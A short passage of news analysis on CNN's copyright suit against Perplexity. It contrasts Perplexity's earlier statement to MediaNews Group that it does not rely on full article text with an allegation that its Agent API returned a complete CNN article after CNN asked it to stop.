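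CNN's case is also narrower than most publishers' suits against other AI companies, because it leaves training out.

Perplexity's correspondence with MediaNews Group, the Tribune's owner, may be useful to CNN. In October 2025, MediaNews's lawyers asked Perplexity whether it was using the group's articles. Perplexity's lawyers replied that it sometimes received "non-verbatim factual summaries" but did not "obtain or rely on the full text of articles". The reply was about MediaNews, not CNN, but if Perplexity's systems work the same way for every publisher, the company will have to explain how its Agent API returned a complete CNN article four months after CNN told it to stop.
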